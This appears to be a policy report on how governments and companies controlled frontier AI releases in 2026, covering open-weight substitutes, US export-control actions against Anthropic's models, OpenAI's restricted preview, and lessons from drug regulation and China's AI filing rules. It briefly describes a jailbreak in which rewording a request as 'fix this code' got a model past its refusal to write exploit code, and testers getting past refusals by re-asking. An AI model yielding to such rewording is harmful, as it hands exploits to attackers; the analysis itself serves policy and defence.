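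Several parts of the programme address the problems that slowed Glasswing. ITPro reported in June that more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, had joined an initiative that helps maintainers turn findings into fixes. In August, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that security companies could build the models into products their customers already use. CyberScoop counted 16 such companies in *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. A small hospital that uses one of these products could benefit from the models without qualifying for access itself.

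In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*, reports that defenders with few resources have priority. In Commey's terms, the subsidy should increase both the number of defenders and how quickly they deploy. But the value of the subsidy doesn't measure the protection it provides, and comparing Daybreak with Glasswing would require a count of installed fixes.

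### How quickly substitutes arrive

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to observe. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same general score. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in November. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out in December.

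The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry later estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

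Kimi K3 was only a partial substitute for the strongest models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models did for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. So three months after Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its partners, a criminal could have used Kimi K3 against a small, badly defended company, but probably not against a well-protected bank.

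An average wait of 6.5 months corresponds to a yearly rate of 1.85 in Commey's formula, about twice the baseline rate for attackers. The table shows defenders' chance of finishing first if they need 4.8 months on average, as in the baseline.

| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | 30-day window | 90-day window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (baseline) | 18% | 42% | 70% |
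| 6.5 months | 17% | 38% | 57% |
| 3 months | 16% | 31% | 38% |

Faster substitutes mostly reduce the value of long windows. If a substitute takes 6.5 months to appear on average, extending a window from six months to a year raises the chance only from 51% to 57% but makes honest users wait twice as long.

These percentages may be too pessimistic about open-weight models, because the formula assumes that a substitute could arrive on any day. If a substitute always took exactly 6.5 months, defenders would have a 74% chance in any longer window. The gaps are also measured from a closed model's public release, but a defender-first window starts earlier. However, sophisticated attackers can also steal weights or buy access to hosted models through intermediaries, and there is no comparable record of how long this takes.

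Open-weight models also become available to attackers and defenders at the same time, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 illustrates. Commey's model leaves this out because it treats the two sides as finding substitutes independently. A foreign open-weight release ends the defenders' lead, but it doesn't by itself put attackers ahead of defenders who were shut out. Attackers get ahead through theft and other means that a law-abiding hospital won't use, or because they have the equipment to run a large model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which a state agency can afford more easily than a small hospital.

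### Low-skilled attackers and irreversible releases

Delay can still be worthwhile when sophisticated attackers already have a substitute, because most people who might misuse a model are not sophisticated. Restricting access might do nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service and still keep a powerful hacking tool from thousands of petty criminals. This is why controlled access does much better in Commey's results when opportunistic misuse is high.

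This benefit also ends once an easy substitute appears. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from the day it announced the model, so users didn't need their own chips, and the model's safeguards didn't stop the British and American testers from using it to develop exploits. Price is also a small obstacle. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for a closed model of similar ability. Unskilled attackers may still struggle to turn a model's output into a successful crime, but that difficulty doesn't come from delaying the release.

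Default safeguards on open weights could deter casual misuse without delaying anyone, even though experts can remove them. Commey's baseline assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective. The safeguards on current open-weight models may deter far less hacking than that. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers mostly solved this by asking again. If safeguards deter almost nobody, a release is in practice minimally restricted. Minimally restricted release was the best policy in only 6.8% of Commey's combinations, compared with 43.6% for safeguarded open weights. The 43.6% figure is therefore weaker support for today's open releases than it seems.

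The other reason for delay is that nobody can recall open weights, whereas a gatekeeper who holds a model back by mistake can release it next month. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger evidence of safety for open weights than for a hosted model.

This argument weakens once someone else has published equally capable weights. Refusing a similar domestic release then prevents little additional harm and still denies honest users whatever advantages that model has. Controls that cover hosted models but exempt open ones, as the American controls of 2026 do, delay the releases that are easiest to reverse while exempting weights that nobody can recall once they are published.

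## How the United States came to control model releases in 2026

By July 2026, US officials were reportedly helping to decide when American AI companies released their models and who could use them, although Congress had passed no law giving officials that power. They gained this role through a voluntary programme, an emergency directive and weeks of private talks. Their involvement is the closest thing so far to a real test of central control over the timing of AI releases.

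### From Mythos to an executive order

The change began in April, when Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release. President Trump had repealed his predecessor's AI order and promised not to burden developers, but within a month of Anthropic's decision his staff were planning tests of new models. On May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House cyber office was drafting a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The same day, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures.

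An executive order took longer because officials disagreed for weeks about how strict and how mandatory the testing should be. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis from a law and policy institute, reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump dropped that draft, saying it might stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, reportedly helped persuade him to drop it and withdrew his objection once the period fell to 30 days.

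### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 gave agencies until August 1 to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for developers to submit their models.

The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult several other officials but doesn't need their agreement. They include the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

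A developer can ask the government whether its model is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this sequence correctly, but many summaries misstate it. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, refers to a 30-day vetting period before public release. The Brennan Center gives the correct sequence in one passage, but in another calls the 30 days the maximum time for testing before broad release.

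The difference affects how long the public might wait. The order sets no limit on how long a developer's partners can have a model before the public does. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on March 1 and to its partners on March 31. If the public has to wait another 60 days, it gets the model on May 30, 90 days after the government did.

Under the framework, developers also "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners. The order contains no rule for disagreements between them, for testing that is unfinished when the 30 days run out, or for problems that officials find but the developer considers minor.

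Section 3(c) provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval for new AI models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers they already have under other laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a company that thought officials were running a licensing system anyway couldn't rely on section 3(c) in court.

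### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Commerce used one of those other laws ten days later. On June 9, Anthropic had released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, the company received a directive barring it from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either version. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was cutting off all customers because it couldn't reliably tell which were foreign.

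The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to CEPA, Fable refused to review some flawed code for security problems but cooperated when they asked it to "fix this code". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

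The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and what happened before the directive. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks, defending the administration, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained that it had received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and no genuine request for cooperation. The accounts may be closer than they sound, since officials could have regarded the ultimatum as their request.

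Some observers suspected that hostility to Anthropic was another motive for the June directive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. But the government restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, which suggests that hostility wasn't the only reason.

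On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30, and Fable was available to the public again the next day.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts what American companies may send abroad. It can privately notify a single company by letter that a certain export now needs a licence, effective immediately. The bureau had used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

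Under the bureau's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether Anthropic releases any technology when it answers a user's prompt. The possible exports are the weights, the answers and access to the model.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers, so a control on them would affect the foreign employees who work with them, not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

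The answers could count if they contain information needed to build or use something under export control, such as certain hacking software. But this wouldn't obviously justify cutting foreigners off from a model that mostly answers harmless questions. The directive also named the two models without specifying any kind of answer.

Access itself is the weakest of the three. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that in 2016 it said merely potential access to technology is not a release. Someone who uses Fable never sees its weights or source code. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. But the deemed export rule doesn't cover software in the form that computers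 run, even though skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, and it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. Another problem was that Commerce's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited a rule about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality.

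Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he was writing the day before the letter became public. The later analysis in the Harvard Law Review, which calls the legal basis novel and uncertain, seems more accurate. Other laws don't clearly provide that authority either. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

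Anthropic complied with the directive within hours. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The government can therefore use an emergency power to control a release long before a court decides whether it has that power.

### OpenAI's limited preview

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

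OpenAI began the preview the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies took part, all approved by the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Sam Altman told staff that approval was case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, so officials probably did have a veto. Nobody published the criteria officials used.

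OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it permanent, because it kept the best tools from users, including defenders. The company also considered its model less dangerous than the request implied. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, GPT-5.6 found flaws and some components of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own.

The Commerce Department's CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. A White House official rejected the description of a green light, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release. Yet the process worked as a release gate, whatever its legal status, because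 OpenAI had changed its launch at the government's request and waited for officials to finish testing.

### Who gets a model first

A week later, the government reportedly went further. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited two people who said officials would decide which organisations got early access. One source said future launches would need explicit approval for each partner. The government would do this through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

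This would exceed what the executive order describes. Section 2 has the clearinghouse coordinate searches for flaws and the distribution of patches, and doesn't mention approving users. Under Section 3, developers and officials choose trusted partners together. If the sources are right, the government had taken over that choice.

However, the sources were anonymous, and the White House again said that companies decide the timing and scope of releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats the claim but relies on the same CNBC reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI kept expanding their own early-access programmes in the autumn. They may have cleared each new group of users with officials first, but neither the companies nor the government has published enough to show whether they did.

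### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework just before its August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's confirmation on August 3 but gave no details of the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through it with staff from leading technology companies.

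Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the framework would cover the most advanced products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A small company that expects to cross the threshold next year therefore can't prepare for the review the way its larger rivals can.

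Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The nonprofit then narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

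- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies join Gold Eagle
- the documents naming the trusted partners
- the legal authority for both programmes

On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) says they total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld that document on three grounds, which generally protect classified information, material that another law makes secret, and internal deliberations.

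Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret. Publishing the hacking tests could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of known weaknesses would help attackers. But those risks don't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts, who decides or how a company can appeal. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether companies in it could share models with foreign governments.

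### What the restrictions achieved

Judging the two interventions is easier when they are side by side.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| How it acted | Export-control directive | Request |
| Length of the restriction | 14 days for the first Mythos users, 18 for Fable | 13 days |
| Who had access meanwhile | No customers at first | About 20 approved companies |
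| What the developer changed | New filter against one jailbreak | "Many changes", none of them public |

The clearest result is Anthropic's new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocking Fable probably had little safety benefit, because attackers could have used other models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

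These findings come from Anthropic, the company whose models were taken offline. The security expert Katie Moussouris agreed with Anthropic and concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, but she was assessing a paper that Anthropic had shown her privately. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old ones, it is hard to see why the models had to be taken offline. The government has not published its evidence, so there may have been a more serious danger.

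An official gave a different reason for the directive, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A defender-first window rests on the same reasoning, but Commerce had also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5. Even if they had kept it, they would have had only 18 days. Under Commey's baseline numbers, defenders have an 11% chance of getting their protection running within that time and before attackers find a substitute. When the government let Fable return, it cited Anthropic's work on the risks and did not announce that its own systems were ready.

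The benefit is even harder to judge for GPT-5.6. Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials, but he didn't describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). The changes could have closed a serious gap or been minor adjustments that OpenAI would have made anyway.

The episode produced some lasting cooperation. Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides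 might have agreed on a response without taking the models offline.

### What they cost and what they missed

The two restrictions lasted about equally long, but withdrawing a model causes more disruption than delaying one. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes the research firm Gartner as calling the June directive the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Companies that had switched to Fable suddenly had to switch back. Few customers can have depended on the model, since it had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available, but removing a model after a year would cause far more disruption.

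Foreign trust in American models may suffer in the longer term. Foreign hospitals, banks and governments learned that the US government could cut off an American model overnight, and some may now keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that such models would be attractive for some purposes, but he thought no other country had enough chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks before the directive. There is no public estimate of how much revenue Anthropic or OpenAI lost.

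The controls also shifted the advantage between competitors. Fable was off the market for most of June while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, which by Anthropic's account could find the same flaws. Fable then returned eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6. The government held back both companies at the same time for only about five days. The controls were unlikely to slow a race to release models, because officials dealt with one company at a time and had published no rule that each company could expect them to apply to its competitor.

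The restrictions missed several sources of the same danger. Older American models stayed on sale, the government couldn't restrict Chinese developers, and the August framework reportedly exempts open weights. The exemption is partly practical, because a voluntary American review couldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in July. But it also covers American open-weight models, which the government could restrict. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, although the United States could still regulate AI at home.

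### The administration's case and its critics

Officials describe the export controls as a last resort and everything since as voluntary. This defence has some merit, because the government had a warning from a credible company, the directive lasted less than three weeks, and outsiders can't rule out that the government knew something worse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the talks had led to "significant progress" on the risks. Altman said government testing is good if the process is "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly.

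Critics on the left reply that no request is voluntary when the same government has just taken a rival's product off the market. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI had been showing officials the model since before the June directive, so it might have agreed to a staged release anyway. But it hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, and Anthropic's experience must have made it harder to refuse.

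The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the executive order issued ten days earlier. That overstates the legal conflict, because section 3(c) of the order leaves the government's other powers intact. It is fairer to say that the controls contradicted what companies had been led to expect.

On the right, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the directive "baffling". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he objected to the administration loosening controls on advanced chips for China while denying Anthropic's models even to close allies. Sacks had defended the directive in June, but in July, reacting to Kimi K3, he worried that America would lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down". Kimi K3 had appeared less than three weeks after the controls on Fable ended.

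Many critics don't object to the government having the power to block releases. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe ones, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that officials lacked proportionate remedies. With such remedies, they might have required a fix to Fable within a week, or restricted only its cyber functions, while everyone else went on using the model.

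## What slow and mistaken approvals cost

Even with better remedies than American officials had in June 2026, a gatekeeper will sometimes misjudge a product. It may mistakenly approve an AI tutor that leaves children worse at reading, or mistakenly delay one that would have taught them well. Slow reviews also delay the products that the gatekeeper judges correctly.

Hardly anyone has measured these costs for AI. China has required many public AI services to pass a review since 2023, but it publishes little about the results. The best evidence comes from medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has vetted before sale since 1938.

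### Why officials may prefer to wait

The victims of a mistaken approval are easier to identify than the victims of a slow one. If an approved medical chatbot tells a man with chest pain to lie down and he dies, his family knows what happened, and so does the official who approved the chatbot. If the same official spends a year reviewing a chatbot that would have sent such patients to hospital, nobody can say which of them it would have saved. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to delay even when delay does more harm.

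American drug law became stricter in this way. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) recounts that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the existing law, although some doctors had received the drug for experiments. Reports of deformed babies in Europe still helped persuade Congress to tighten the law in 1962. Until then, the FDA had up to 180 days to object that a new drug wasn't safe. The 1962 amendments removed the time limit, required manufacturers to prove that a drug also worked, and gave the FDA power over clinical trials.

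Peltzman found similar caution in hospitals, where expert committees often chose which drugs to stock. A year after launch, drugs introduced in 1960–62 made up 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories and 14.0% of sales elsewhere. Three years later the hospitals had almost caught up, at 11.8% compared with 13.6%, so they had apparently been slow to accept drugs they later found useful. Peltzman suggests that large institutions avoid risk because one wrong decision affects many patients and attracts publicity, but he acknowledges that committees may just be slow.

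Officials can also lean toward approval when the people who lose from a delay are powerful. OpenAI could complain publicly about the limits on GPT-5.6 and send experts to Washington to answer questions. A small developer can't do that, and neither can a patient who has never heard of the product that would have helped. A release authority might well be too lenient with large companies and too cautious with everyone else.

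### A rule for setting the threshold

An authority that gave full weight to both mistakes would compare their expected costs. Let p be the probability that an application is harmful, H the net harm of approving it if it is, and B the net benefit lost by holding it back if it isn't. Approval is the better choice when

p × H < (1 − p) × B

or, rearranged, when p is below B/(B + H). If H is 90 and B is 10, the authority should approve any application with less than a 10% chance of being harmful. If H is 990, the limit falls to 1%.

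The authority has to estimate p from tests, and tests are imperfect. Suppose that one application in ten is harmful and that each application gets a danger score. Harmless applications score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, but individual scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an application with score x is harmful are e^(2x − 2)/9. The best cut-off is the score at which these odds equal B/H:

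x = 1 + ½ × ln(9B/H)

The authority should hold back anything that scores higher. The table shows how the cut-off moves with the harm and the benefit.

| Harm (H) | Benefit (B) | Best cut-off score | Harmful applications approved | Harmless applications held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 900 | 10 | −0.15 | 2% | 56% |
| 90 | 40 | 1.69 | 38% | 5% |

The best policy holds back more than half of the harmless applications when the harm is ten times the benefit, and it approves more than a third of the harmful ones when the benefit is four times the harm. A high rate of either mistake therefore does not prove that a gatekeeper is doing a bad job.

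Changing the cut-off makes one kind of mistake less common and the other more common, but a better test can make both less common. If harmful applications scored 3 on average instead of 2, the best cut-off in the first row would approve only 7% of them and hold back 7% of the harmless ones.

Suppose officials in the same example are too cautious, and count only a fifth of the benefit they hold back because nobody blames them for the rest. With the costs in the first row, they would choose a cut-off of about 0.2. They would approve 4% of harmful applications instead of 16%, but they would hold back 42% of harmless ones, and the expected cost per application would rise from 2.9 to 4.1.

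B and H also depend on how long a mistake lasts before someone corrects it. The rule leaves out what the authority might learn by waiting, which was central to the planner models.

### New drugs after 1962

Peltzman tried to measure how much patients lost because of the 1962 amendments. He began with new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the new law, he built a statistical model from 1948–62 data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole drop to the amendments. The cost of developing each drug had also roughly doubled, and companies had to wait at least two more years for a return.

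Patients could still have gained from the amendments if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman therefore used prices and sales to estimate what new drugs were worth to buyers beyond what they paid. For the drugs introduced in a typical year, this surplus fell from $51.9 million a year before the amendments to $9.9 million a year after them.

Some of the earlier surplus might have been illusory because doctors were prescribing drugs that didn't work. If so, sales of the older group should have fallen as doctors learned from experience, but they hardly did. Peltzman estimated that only $0.4 million was wasted on ineffective drugs in the first year. Overall, he estimated that each year of the new law cost patients $330 million to $400 million in lost future benefits, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He thought the figures would have been much the same if Congress had simply set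 an arbitrary quota on new drugs.

The most serious objection is that the estimate leaves out safety, which Peltzman discusses in a separate study. The estimate compares the loss of useful drugs with wasted money, but not with deaths or birth defects that stricter trials may have prevented.

His forecast is also open to doubt, since it rests on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, and he assumed that it would have recovered without them. If researchers were running out of easy discoveries, the law caused less of the decline than he estimated. A comparison with Britain gives Peltzman some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, and a worldwide shortage of ideas wouldn't explain that change.

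Another weakness is that Peltzman measured a drug's value by its sales. Many patients recover whatever they take, so a doctor may go on prescribing a useless drug for years, and Peltzman's method would count it as valuable. He checked his results against reviews by the American Medical Association. Reading these as critically as he could, he found doubts about the effectiveness or price of 16 of the 80 reviewed drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman considered this too weak to show that the law had improved the mix of drugs, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. But the share of doubtful drugs fell by about half, as supporters of the law would have expected.

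Peltzman warned against taking his numbers too literally. The study is good evidence that a release gate can greatly reduce the number of new products, partly by making them more expensive to develop, but much weaker evidence that this one did more harm than good.

*Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, so delay can do far more harm than usual in an emergency. It also argues that cost-benefit studies should count the unapproved and possibly unsafe treatments that people use while they wait. Developers and customers who can't get a new AI model have similar alternatives, including open-weight models with weaker safeguards.

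### One standard for every disease

A clinical trial can make a useless drug look effective by luck. The usual statistical standard limits the chance of this to 2.5%, whether the drug treats a mild illness or a fatal one. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculate a separate limit for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases, chosen to minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. They weigh the two mistakes using US data on each disease's burden.

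In the study's 2015 working paper, the best limit is 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments. These patients lose far more if the FDA rejects a drug that works than if they take one that doesn't. For prostate cancer, which kills a smaller share of patients, the best limit is 1.2%. The usual standard is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

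These limits come from a model and would change with different assumptions about side effects or how many experimental drugs work. A limit of 27.9% would let through more than a quarter of the useless drugs that reach a trial, which could make it harder for doctors to know what to prescribe. The general point still seems right, and an AI authority with a single pass mark would probably be too strict with a tool for diagnosing rare cancers and too lax with one that only makes adverts more persuasive.

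### Approvals just before a deadline

Complaints about slow reviews led the United States to set target times for the FDA in the 1990s. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

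*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with those it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

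Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also challenged some of the data. The results could also arise because difficult cases take longer and pile up near the deadline, but the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which should have been at least as difficult.

If the effect is real, reviewers who were short of time probably gave some drugs the benefit of the doubt. Deadlines limit delay but can cause mistaken approvals. The same could happen with the 30-day review in the American executive order, especially if a company submits a model much more complicated than the last one.

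### China's review of AI services

China's review applies to AI itself, so it is a more direct comparison than the review of medicines. Its legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on August 15. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator (Xie and Zhao, 2023, *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Safety Assessment Requirements*).

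A company that offers its own model must complete a filing, while one whose product calls a model that has already passed only needs to register the product with the local internet office. According to Guangzhou's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*, filings go through the provincial office to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes a list of the services that pass. In effect, a new chatbot has to pass this filing before it can be released.

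The safety assessment follows a technical standard. The February 2024 version, published by China's cybersecurity standards committee, listed 31 risks, including discrimination, violations of privacy and content that undermines socialist values. Developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Without the 5% limit, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything. A national standard with much the same approach replaced this version in November 2025.

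These tests mostly cover the content of a model's answers. They don't measure how well it can break into a computer network, which was the American government's main worry in 2026. A Chinese approval is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe in that respect, and the speed of Chinese reviews is a poor guide to how long a thorough test of hacking ability would take.

The number of approved services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By October 31, 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (November 20, 2026). In September and October, 133 services completed filing and 224 applications completed registration.

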